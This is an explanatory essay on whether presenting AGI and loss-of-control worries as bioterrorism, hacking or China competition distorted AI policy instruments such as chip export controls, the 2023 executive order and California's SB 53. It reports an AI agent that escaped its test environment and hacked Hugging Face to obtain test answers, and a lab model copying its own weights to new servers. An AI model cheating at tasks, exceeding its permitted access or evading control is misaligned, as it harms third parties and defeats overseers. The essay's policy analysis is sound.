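# Whether reframing AGI concerns distorted AI policy instruments

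## What does it mean to say that reframing distorted AI policy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any cognitive task. Since 2022 governments, notably the United States, have restricted the sale of advanced chips, opened offices that test new AI models, imposed reporting requirements on the companies that build them, and spent public money on computing. Some of the people who shaped these measures worried about AGI, especially AI that escapes human control, but the public case for the measures mostly rested on more familiar dangers, namely bioterrorism, hacking and China. "Reframing" here means presenting a concern about AGI in terms of another, more accepted concern. Critics think reframing left governments with the wrong policy instruments, while defenders think governments would have hardly any without it.

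### The dangers and the tools

A single system that could draft a merger contract, design a circuit and run the payroll, each as well as a good professional, would come close to being AGI. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can do nothing else. Definitions differ in their details. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor choose a definition and reports that most of them combined human-level performance with breadth and a degree of autonomy.

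Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, where the system does what that person wants. The standard example is a small group with no trained biologist that gets a model to guide it through making a biological weapon.

In misalignment, the problem is the system itself, which pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models was being tested for hacking skill when it escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed about the word "rogue". One thought the agent had simply cheated at its task, while another pointed out that hacking an outside company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it. Neither reading requires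 the agent to have been malicious, and a system can be misaligned without malice.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto rented servers in several countries, so that the copies keep running after its developer switches off the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, describes a limited laboratory version of this: given the opportunity, a model copied to new servers the code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that researchers had presented to it as its own. Writing before the Hugging Face break-in, the experts judged that the systems of early 2026 could not escape human control outside the laboratory.

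*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from loss of control, which are easy to confuse: a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, but a misaligned system may also stay controllable if the safeguards around it are good enough. A government that fears loss of control can therefore work on the system's aims or on the safeguards, which call for different tools.

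A policy instrument is the tool a government uses, such as a test, a reporting duty, a licence, a trade restriction, a subsidy or a ban. It is separate from the government's aim and its stated reason. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two AI models made by Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, an entry in a database of government measures, lists that restriction under international trade, with "export ban" as the instrument. Fear of hackers, of China or of AGI could have led to the same ban and the same entry.

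### The two views

The case for reframing begins with the claim that few legislators will vote for a law against machines escaping human control, a harm no constituent has suffered, while many will vote for one against home-made pathogens. A government office set up to test whether AI models help people make pathogens also acquires staff, secure computers and access to unreleased models, which it can later use to study other risks. Uuk and colleagues note that persuasion and autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself and keep running) matter for misuse as well as for loss of control, so money spent measuring them helps with both. On this view, reframed policy should be compared with the law that would exist if everyone had talked about AGI, and there may have been no such law.

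Critics reply that the reason given for a policy instrument shapes its design. Drafters concerned about misuse try to identify malicious users and keep the system from them, but a misaligned system is dangerous in anyone's hands. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made this point when the British government's testing body (UK AISI) changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares looking only at misuse to "ignoring the safety of an airplane and only worrying about who the pilot is".

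The critics' complaint about competition with China is more serious, because in that case the policy tool might do active harm. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and one of the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, argues that racing pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If Brundage is right, a subsidy meant to win the race increases the danger that worried some of its supporters. A legislature that has passed something with "AI safety" in the title may also consider the job done, and never fund alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue intended aims and accept correction) or adopt a development limit (a rule that stops or slows the building of more capable AI).

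Much of the dispute is factual and concerns what governments would have done without any reframing, and how easily a tool built for one risk can be adapted to another.

### What a charge of distortion has to show

A mismatch is a gap between the risk that moved a policy's authors and the risk that its instrument can reduce. Distortion is narrower: it is a mismatch that reframing caused. To bring the charge against a particular instrument, a critic has to show that:

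1. concern about AGI moved the policy's authors;
2. the instrument fits the stated risk better than it fits the risk that moved them;
3. the wording caused that gap.

The first condition is hard to apply because people who worry about AGI worry about different things. The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI's main threat to national security to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction and the means of mass subversion. A legislator who shares Fearon's concern and writes a bioweapons law has not reframed it. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain years before AGI, when rival states may misjudge one another, are more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. For someone who agrees with her, a policy of speed responds directly to the danger. A critic who finds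 "AGI" in an official's old emails still has to find out which danger the official had in mind before judging whether the policy fits it.

None of the three conditions implies another. Suppose officials who fear loss of control create a duty to report serious incidents and justify it by citing cyberattacks. If the duty covers break-ins by an unsupervised AI system as well as by criminals, the officials left their motive unstated, but no gap followed. A law against AI-assisted fraud fits fraud far better than it fits loss of control, but if the legislators who wrote it never considered AGI, that fit simply reflects the law's purpose.

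Wording, for its part, can steer an instrument with AGI nowhere in the picture. A bill that its sponsor presents as consumer protection may go to one committee, and the same bill presented as national security to another, and the two committees oversee different agencies with different habits. (Strictly, the third condition needs a gap to explain. The influence of words on tools does not.)

The terms used in AI policy can also change while the policy instruments stay the same. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the new term covers whatever American law already defined as AI, and the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft something better. Researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" to mean AI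 that far exceeds people across almost all cognitive tasks, but an American official who uses the new term may be referring to a chatbot on a tax website.

### Concealing a reason and choosing one

The word "reframing" suggests bad faith, and sometimes bad faith is involved. An official who thinks the bioweapons danger is trivial, and invokes it only to slow the building of AGI, hides the real reason. But most people who back a policy have several reasons for it. An adviser may sincerely believe both that AI could help a terrorist and that AI could escape human control, but mention only terrorism to a sceptical senator who already accepts that it is a problem. The adviser is choosing which sincere reason to present, as people commonly do when they argue for a policy.

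A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the speaker would still support the instrument without the unspoken reason. The adviser would, but the official would not. The two cases can look identical from outside because neither public record mentions AGI, so only private papers or testimony about motives could distinguish them.

Whether the reframing was honest emphasis or concealment matters a good deal for blame, and for whether voters knew what they were getting. It matters less for how well the law fits the original concern, because an entirely honest choice of emphasis can still produce a law that covers only the emphasised danger. Concealment also makes that gap harder to fix, since the official cannot easily ask for a clause on loss of control without revealing what the first law was for, whereas the adviser can go back to the senator a year later and ask for one.

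### Other causes of a mismatch

Even where the first two conditions hold, at least four things besides reframing could have opened the gap.

Industry interests are the most obvious possible source of distortion. A company that wants to keep building has good reason to prefer screening for dangerous customers to a limit on capability, however anyone frames the concerns. Companies have found sympathy in the US government, where the vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. But companies' interests are mixed. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).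 The same article gives the unit's yearly allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Existing legal powers also limit the choice of policy instrument, because officials in a hurry use the statutes they have. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export law. Rozenshtein (2026) judged that authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An essay on the *Harvard Law Review* blog found the fit awkward, because the department's letter named the models while the rules it relied on govern the "release" of controlled items. An official who feared loss of control and said so publicly, but had only an export statute, would still have produced an export control. New bodies do not necessarily bring new legal powers. The Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders President Trump named in October 2026, has no statutory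 authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

Party politics is harder to separate from reframing, since it is often the reason people reframe. The Center for AI Policy observed that by early 2025 some people took "AI safety" to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. UK AISI's restated mission expressly left out bias and freedom of speech. If hostility to the phrase led sponsors to talk about security instead, and that change narrowed the policy tool, then politics acted through the wording, and the claim that reframing distorted policy still holds. But if a broader tool would have lacked the votes under any name, the wording made no difference.

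The last rival cause is that nobody may have had a better tool to offer. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explicitly lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, so reframing cannot explain a shortage of good tests there. Yet when Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties relevant to loss of control, they found no study sound enough to firmly establish that a property was present. They rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", a grade for its quality and direction, not an estimate of probability. They add that for the most dangerous properties, a realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly.

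### An invented law

Suppose a legislature requires developers to test, before release, whether each frontier model helps novices make a biological weapon. Testers give one group of novices the model and another group a search engine, compare the two groups' plans, and send the results to the government. The sponsor's speeches are all about bioterrorism.

The charge that reframing distorted AI policy first requires that the sponsor was motivated by concerns about AGI. This condition is met if the sponsor's papers show a long-standing worry about AI systems that resist shutdown, but the charge fails if they show only a fear of engineered pandemics.

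The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. The invented test measures one capability, knowledge of weapons, which might matter if a misaligned system ever had a use for a pathogen. It doesn't measure propensity, because the testers supply the bad intentions themselves. Testing "before release" is a sensible deadline for misuse, since the public gets access at release, but it can be too late for a loss of control. The agent that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and one of the models behind it was unreleased, as Stokel-Walker notes. The law therefore fits bioterrorism much better than it fits the sponsor's worry, so the second condition, fit, holds. It doesn't hold absolutely, because an agency that receives the results has a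 channel to the developers that it lacked before, and might use it for other questions.

The wording of a statute does not show whether reframing distorted it, because the same omission can have different causes. Suppose the first draft also required a test for evading human oversight, and the committee removed that clause. If the committee's lawyer cut it because it fell outside the scope of a bioweapons bill, then reframing weakened the law. But a developer's lobbyists might have got it removed, the agency might have had no power to demand such a test, one party might have refused to vote for anything associated with "AI safety", or the government's own scientists might have advised that no such test worked yet. In those cases the sponsor ends up with the same inadequate law, but reframing is not the cause.

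The real instruments and changes of name in dispute fall between October 2022 and December 2026:

- 7 October 2022: US controls on advanced chips for China
- 30 October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI
- 20 January 2025: President Trump's repeal of that order
- 14 February 2025: UK AISI's change of name
- 3 June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute's change of name to CAISI
- 10 July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI
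- 29 September 2025: California's frontier model law
- 12 to 30 June 2026: the export directive on two Anthropic models
- 29 September 2026: the "super intelligence" order and a voluntary industry accord
- 28 November 2026: the end of the 60 days for drafting a legal definition of super intelligence

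## Did officials act on AGI concerns they did not state?

The most direct evidence that concern about AGI moved American policymakers comes from Ben Buchanan, who joined the White House staff in 2021 and later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he describes how a handful of staff got the administration to restrict China's access to advanced chips before most of Washington was paying attention to AI. They believed more about AI than the government said in public. It is harder to establish whether they were concerned about AGI, and if so, what concerned them.

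### Buchanan's account

Buchanan names the other members of the group as Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. They shared a belief that more computing power would produce better AI. Around 2020 researchers published "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves, fairly predictably, as its developers train it with more computation. Buchanan gives most weight to a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic, and to OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, which suggested that spending more on computation did improve capability. If the pattern held, the country with the best chips would have the best AI, and the United States and its allies controlled the supply of those chips. Buchanan says that in 2021 he believed all this but "couldn't prove" it to anyone.

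The group did not win the argument until 2022. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, heard them out while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the White House's time. Buchanan remembers someone in a meeting saying that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory, but that this was practice.

In public, the administration justified the chip controls by citing what the chips could already do, mainly nuclear weapons work and code-breaking. Buchanan says everything in that justification was true and the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He distinguishes them from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. When the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that the act had not been an AGI policy from the start, Buchanan agreed that it was "not an AGI-focused policy at all". He called it a supply-chain policy that people could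 arrive at without believing in AGI, and credited Chhabra and Khan for it.

By this account, the staff chose which sincere reason to present rather than hiding their real one, since Buchanan would have wanted the controls anyway. But his claim doesn't cover how strict the controls should be. A government worried about bomb design and code-breaking might have tried to keep chips only from military laboratories. The October 2022 rules set a presumption of denial for all of China, and Buchanan says his own view was always "maximalist". The expectation that AI would become very powerful helps explain that strictness, but so does the simpler worry that a chip sold to any Chinese company can end up with the army.

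Unlike Buchanan, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being near. The article favoured looser controls partly because AI progress seemed to have levelled off. Developments in 2026 have not supported that view, but the article could still be right about what the case for strict controls depends on.

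### What officials said at the time

Buchanan was speaking three years after the event. He is writing a book about AI and disclosed in the interview that he does some advising for Anthropic, which favours chip controls. Chhabra has since become Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Both benefit from appearing to have foreseen AI's importance, but they also have a reason to play down AGI's role in the policy, because a policy is easier to defend when it doesn't rest on a disputed forecast. Statements from before October 2022 are less likely to be affected by either incentive.

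Those statements support Buchanan on computing power. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policymakers should focus on computing power instead of data. At a public event on 30 September 2022, a week before the controls came out and two months before ChatGPT's release, Chhabra was asked about new restrictions on Nvidia's best chips. He mentioned what some countries might do with them in modelling, large language models and weapons development (transcript in Brookings, *Global China*, 2022). He also noted that the restrictions took account of how fast chips exchange data, which matters when a great many are linked together.

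The moderator asked Chhabra whether the CHIPS Act was about meeting demand for electronics or about staying at the forefront of AI. Chhabra answered that technological leadership and supply-chain security were both critical objectives, and talked mostly about factories, workers and research programmes. Buchanan said something similar three years later, but put less emphasis on leadership.

The government's written justification also matches Buchanan's memory. The background summary to one of the October rules describes Chinese supercomputers that improve calculations for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called its analysis of the new rules *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The interest in AI was therefore public, but any concern about AGI or about AI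 escaping human control was not.

In 2022, Sullivan gathered agencies in the Situation Room to work through how an AI arms race with China might go. The possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI, according to a later account in The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. So officials did discuss AGI that year, as one contingency among several.

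Sullivan was more specific in August 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that in office he had taken very seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years, and that policy had to allow for it. He sorted the issues into security, economics, society and existential questions, and called the existential ones "too imponderable at the moment". When pressed, he said he took them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them than to deal with cyberattacks, for example. No other senior official has come as close to answering whether officials acted on AGI concerns they did not state. Sullivan planned for AGI as a possibility but mostly left aside the danger of losing control of it. He said this was because he didn't know what to do about it, a reason that has little to do with what Congress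 or the public would accept.

Considerations other than AGI also helped determine how far the controls went. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan attributed their extent to the risk of Chinese retaliation, a wish to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and the need to win support from allies, companies and a divided government.

### What they said in private

People who suspect a hidden AGI agenda often cite reports of private conversations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that concern about AGI partly drove the controls, and that officials came to believe the United States had to stop China from reaching AGI first. Part of its evidence is Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China", whatever those officials said in public.

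But the Axios reporters described officials who wanted to keep China from winning at AI, and did not mention AGI in that passage. If officials had been using China as cover for a worry about AGI, one would expect them to talk about China in speeches and AGI in private, but the reporters heard about China in private. The officials also raised ethics, misinformation and jobs, but ranked them well below China.

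By January 2025, much of the concern was public. Sullivan, speaking on the record for the same article, warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and added, "I personally am not an AI doomer." Five days earlier, a reporter at a White House briefing had asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He talked about how fast AI would transform the world rather than choosing China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

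The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a much longer history of the controls based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, does not mention AGI. It is about chips, military power and China. It starts before Biden, when the first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines. Biden's staff began planning controls on chipmaking equipment during the transition and later extended the plan to AI chips. Some controls would very likely have followed even if no one in the White House had been thinking about AGI.

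The Wire China also quotes Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, who has a different theory of the unstated motive. He called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and said the real aim was economic competition. Ball served in the later administration and was interpreting other people's decisions. If he is right, officials presented an economic concern as a military one, and neither concern was about AGI.

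### The people and the money

The officials' earlier careers are another line of evidence. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, where Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan co-wrote reports that urged tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. McGuire led research at a congressional commission on AI that recommended export controls in 2021. All five had joined the Biden administration by that year, The Wire China reports. According to Transformer's summary, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

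Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded CSET, RAND (a research organisation that Matheny went on to run) and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

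In 2023 some of the press presented these connections as hidden influence. One article traced the controls to "longtermists", people who give great moral weight to the distant future and so worry a lot about human extinction. It cited a CSET paper on export controls from February 2020, Matheny's call to a House committee that September for multilateral controls, and similar Senate testimony from Khan in March 2021. This is weak evidence of secrecy, since Matheny and Khan made their arguments to Congress. The article also hedged, concluding that longtermists had at least approved of the policy, even if they had not produced it.

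Shared employers and a shared funder show that people worried about catastrophe were in a position to shape the controls, but not what any of them wanted a particular rule to do. Transformer's chronology fits poorly with its claim about 2022, because it places the growth of officials' concern about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first rules. The chronology fits the later tightening better. Towards the end of Biden's term, TIME described some officials as reasoning that whichever superpower reached AGI first would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

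*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay highly critical of the controls, says the idea of governing AI by restricting computing hardware first spread among people who worked on AI alignment. They were initially concerned that anyone might misuse advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, the focus narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or reach AGI first. The essay adds that the official justification focused on supercomputers and weapons and overlooked the civilian products that Chinese AI companies actually work on.

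If this history is right, a proposal for making AI development safer became a way of holding back one country. But the proposal's origins don't establish why officials adopted it, since they could have had reasons that the alignment researchers behind it would reject.

### Safety or beating China?

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long ranked AI among the gravest risks. Effective altruists disagree about what their colleagues in Washington wanted. They argued about this online in late 2024, after a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

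Some saw the chip controls as simply hawkish and said that everything they had read in favour of the controls was about beating China. Others remembered CSET as opposing escalation. They said it had spent its early years debunking exaggerated claims about Chinese AI because its staff thought false fears would feed a race. They also said export controls appealed partly because they set China back without directly speeding up the United States.

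Another person suggested that working in Washington had changed people's views. On this account, it is hard to be taken seriously there while saying both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to build it before China does, so people who wanted to be heard came to believe the US had to hurry. That would be an unusual kind of reframing, because the speakers would have come to believe the argument they adopted.

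None of this is strong evidence. Much of it was hearsay, and one participant who passed on reports of hawkish leaders thought there was about an even chance that the reports were true. Still, two people can both be "concerned about AGI" and want different things from the same rule. Someone who fears that China will get AGI first can regard chip controls as a direct, undistorted response to that concern. For someone who fears misaligned AGI from any country, the controls help only if the United States uses its lead to make AI safer.

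Buchanan's comments to ChinaTalk suggest that he had in mind AGI as a source of national power more than AGI as something people might fail to control, though one interview is thin evidence of his motives. He said the best defence of the controls is that a lead in computing power "buys us time", and that a country gets no credit for the time it gained if it wastes it. He then dwelt on using that time to get AI into the military and the intelligence agencies faster than rivals do, and didn't mention alignment research as a use for it.

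### A large forecast and few policies

In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed Buchanan and asked why such a large forecast had produced so little policy. Buchanan had said that the administration was laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein replied that he was frustrated by how often people said that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, then gave vague answers when he asked what to do about it. As Klein understood it, the government had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies only for safety data. He wondered whether people weren't thinking creatively enough or whether it was too early.

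Buchanan answered that some humility was in order, because a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He saw no inconsistency in concluding from trend lines that a transformative technology was coming soon while still lacking "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He considered the chip controls unusual because they were worth adopting early whatever happened next. He also said that institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, the testing body now called CAISI, would give the next administration a starting point, whichever party won.

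Some readers concluded that officials hadn't really believed the forecast, because anyone who expected private companies to overturn the world's balance of power would have tried to nationalise or stop them. That doesn't necessarily follow, since people often believe in a danger without knowing how to address it. But it is also hard to argue that officials' belief drove policy when it changed so little of what the government did.

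The exchange is a bigger problem for critics of reframing, who tend to assume that officials know the right instrument for AGI and replace it with another to suit their audience. Ten days after the interview, Timothy B. Lee, who once worked for Klein, responded in Understanding AI with *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, asking what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. RAND has run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior national security officials and recommend a response to a crisis, to find out how the government should react. If officials knew of no better instrument, reframing cannot have displaced one, and ignorance is the simplest explanation for why their actions did not match their concerns.

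But proposals did exist by 2023, including a slowdown in research, a scheme of audits and licences, and public money for safety research, which Klein favoured at the time. They lacked general agreement, but a government can fund alignment research without a detailed plan. Critics can also say that the lack of a plan was partly an effect of the framing, since officials who talk only about pathogens and chips give few people a reason to work on loss of control. Sullivan made a related point when he told ChinaTalk that government and companies were building strategy on "hidden assumptions" about how close AGI is. On the other hand, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse not to act, while existing systems affect people now. Critics can still claim that reframing slowed the search for better tools, but that is much harder to prove than the claim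 that it pushed aside a known one.

### How far AGI concern moved each policy

There is strong evidence that the staff who designed the chip controls acted on an expectation that AI would become much more powerful. Buchanan's testimony and his 2020 essay both support this, and Chhabra's remarks before the rules came out are consistent with it. The evidence that they were thinking of AGI in particular is moderate for 2022 and stronger for the later rules. In both periods, it mostly concerns the possibility that China might develop AGI first. The evidence that they acted out of fear of losing control of AI is weak.

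The 2023 executive order is harder to judge. AGI likely played some part, since Buchanan told Klein that the administration was preparing for systems more capable than any it would see in office, and the order came almost a year after ChatGPT, when by Transformer's account AGI was on officials' minds. But when Buchanan explained to ChinaTalk why the government had made companies turn over safety test results, he cited bioterrorism and cyberattacks, which he called rare but severe risks that nobody else has an incentive to manage. He was out of office by then and had little reason to disguise his motives. So misuse was probably a real reason for the order, but his explanation does not show whether loss of control was another.

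The CHIPS Act does not qualify as a case of officials acting on unstated AGI concerns. Buchanan described it as supply-chain policy, though claiming an AGI motive would have made him look more far-sighted. In the year it passed, Chhabra said it had two aims, technological leadership and supply-chain security, and tied neither to AGI. Some of its supporters may have had AGI in mind, but no testimony or document from the time suggests that the people who drafted it did.

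## What did reframed concerns achieve in law?

American officials rarely mentioned losing control of AI when they defended their policies. Yet loss of control appears in a 2023 presidential order, in laws that California and New York adopted in 2025, and in a European code of practice. The three American texts list it last of three dangers, after weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It may have been included because of the other two, which is the main argument for reframing.

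### How a borrowed reason helps

A president needs a statute to demand a company's test results, and Congress has never passed one about AGI. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, explain that section 705 lets a president survey companies to find out what the country's industry can do, and that the act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure. That definition clearly covers the threat of a hacker shutting down a power grid, but it covers a model that resists being switched off only once somebody has described the model as a threat to defence or infrastructure.

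The act shaped the order's wording. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text printed in the Federal Register, requires companies to report in order to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This is an odd purpose for a safety rule, because it treats AI as a supply that could run short, but it is the kind of purpose the act recognises.

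Another part of the order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models. President Biden based this requirement on emergency economic powers and a national emergency over malicious hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. No president had declared an emergency about AGI, so the rules had to be about models that could help hackers. Export law likewise requires a national security or foreign policy reason to restrict exports.

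Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest going further with the Defense Production Act by using section 708 for agreements not to deploy models with certain capabilities. The section lets a president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements, and gives those that take part a defence against antitrust claims. Many people who worry about AGI would welcome such an agreement, which competition law might otherwise forbid, but the protection exists only for national defence.

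Security language also lets people support the same measure without agreeing about AGI. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a stand-off between "doomers", who wanted the government or a third party to test models before release, and "accelerationists", who wanted as little government intervention as possible. By May 2026 the Trump administration, which had been in the accelerationist camp, was reportedly planning an order to help AI companies share information with government cybersecurity programmes. It had apparently come to take the hacking abilities of new models seriously, which did not require it to adopt a view about AGI.

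"Safety" had become a difficult word to use with that administration. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship about race and gender.

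Attorneys general from both parties responded to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and later sued. Their announcements were about hacking and cybersecurity. The incident was also a small-scale loss of control, because an AI agent had left a sealed environment without permission. But an attorney general can act on a break-in that has a victim without having any opinion about AGI.

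The remaining benefit, protection from ridicule, is harder to measure. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* joked that legislators in California and New York were worried about a model going "semi-sentient". Neither law mentions sentience, and the joke refers to a clause about a model that evades its developer's control. A bill with only that clause would presumably have attracted more ridicule. But the weapons clauses did not prevent the joke, and one joke is poor evidence that any legislator would have voted differently without them.

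### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 opens with fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and national security. Its paragraph on the most pressing security risks names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Loss of control turns up later, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". ("Dual-use" ordinarily describes goods with both civilian and military uses.) To meet the definition, a model must:

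- be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from the data without people labelling them;
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does.

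The order then gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what is going on.

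The definition introduces its examples with "such as", so a model could qualify through some other danger, and the order of the examples doesn't affect their legal weight. The final sentence says that a model still meets the definition even if its developer has fitted safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained in an annotated text published by CNAS (2023) that this is because a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can often remove the safeguards.

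The third example is vaguer than the others because "permitting" could mean either that the model deceives its overseers or that somebody uses the model to deceive them, though the first reading is more natural. The CNAS annotation describes all three examples as potential national security risks. A reader who cared only about national security could therefore accept the clause on control without thinking about AGI.

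Companies that were developing these models, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

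Self-replication is a loss-of-control topic, so the government would have learned something from those results about the danger. But the interim list omits deception, which the definition names as a means of evasion. The duty also covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. The order required the Energy Department to build its own tests for, at a minimum, nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy threats, but that provision did not mention control. The reporting section did not allow the government to stop a model, whatever the reports contained.

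Companies handed over some test results, as Buchanan told ChinaTalk. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty to report on self-replication lasted less than 15 months.

### California's SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California's drafters did not need to reframe their concerns to have the power to act, because a state legislature can regulate businesses without citing national defence. Even so, the legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and list loss of control third, after hacking and biological attacks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September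 2025*, 2025). The law openly names loss of control but does not mention AGI, so it is only partly a case of reframing.

The duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

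1. gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item in California's law covers a model that attacks without supervision, while its counterpart in the 2023 order covered models that enable cyberattacks. Two of the three items therefore concern AI acting on its own, so loss of control is a larger part of this law than its place at the end of the list suggests.

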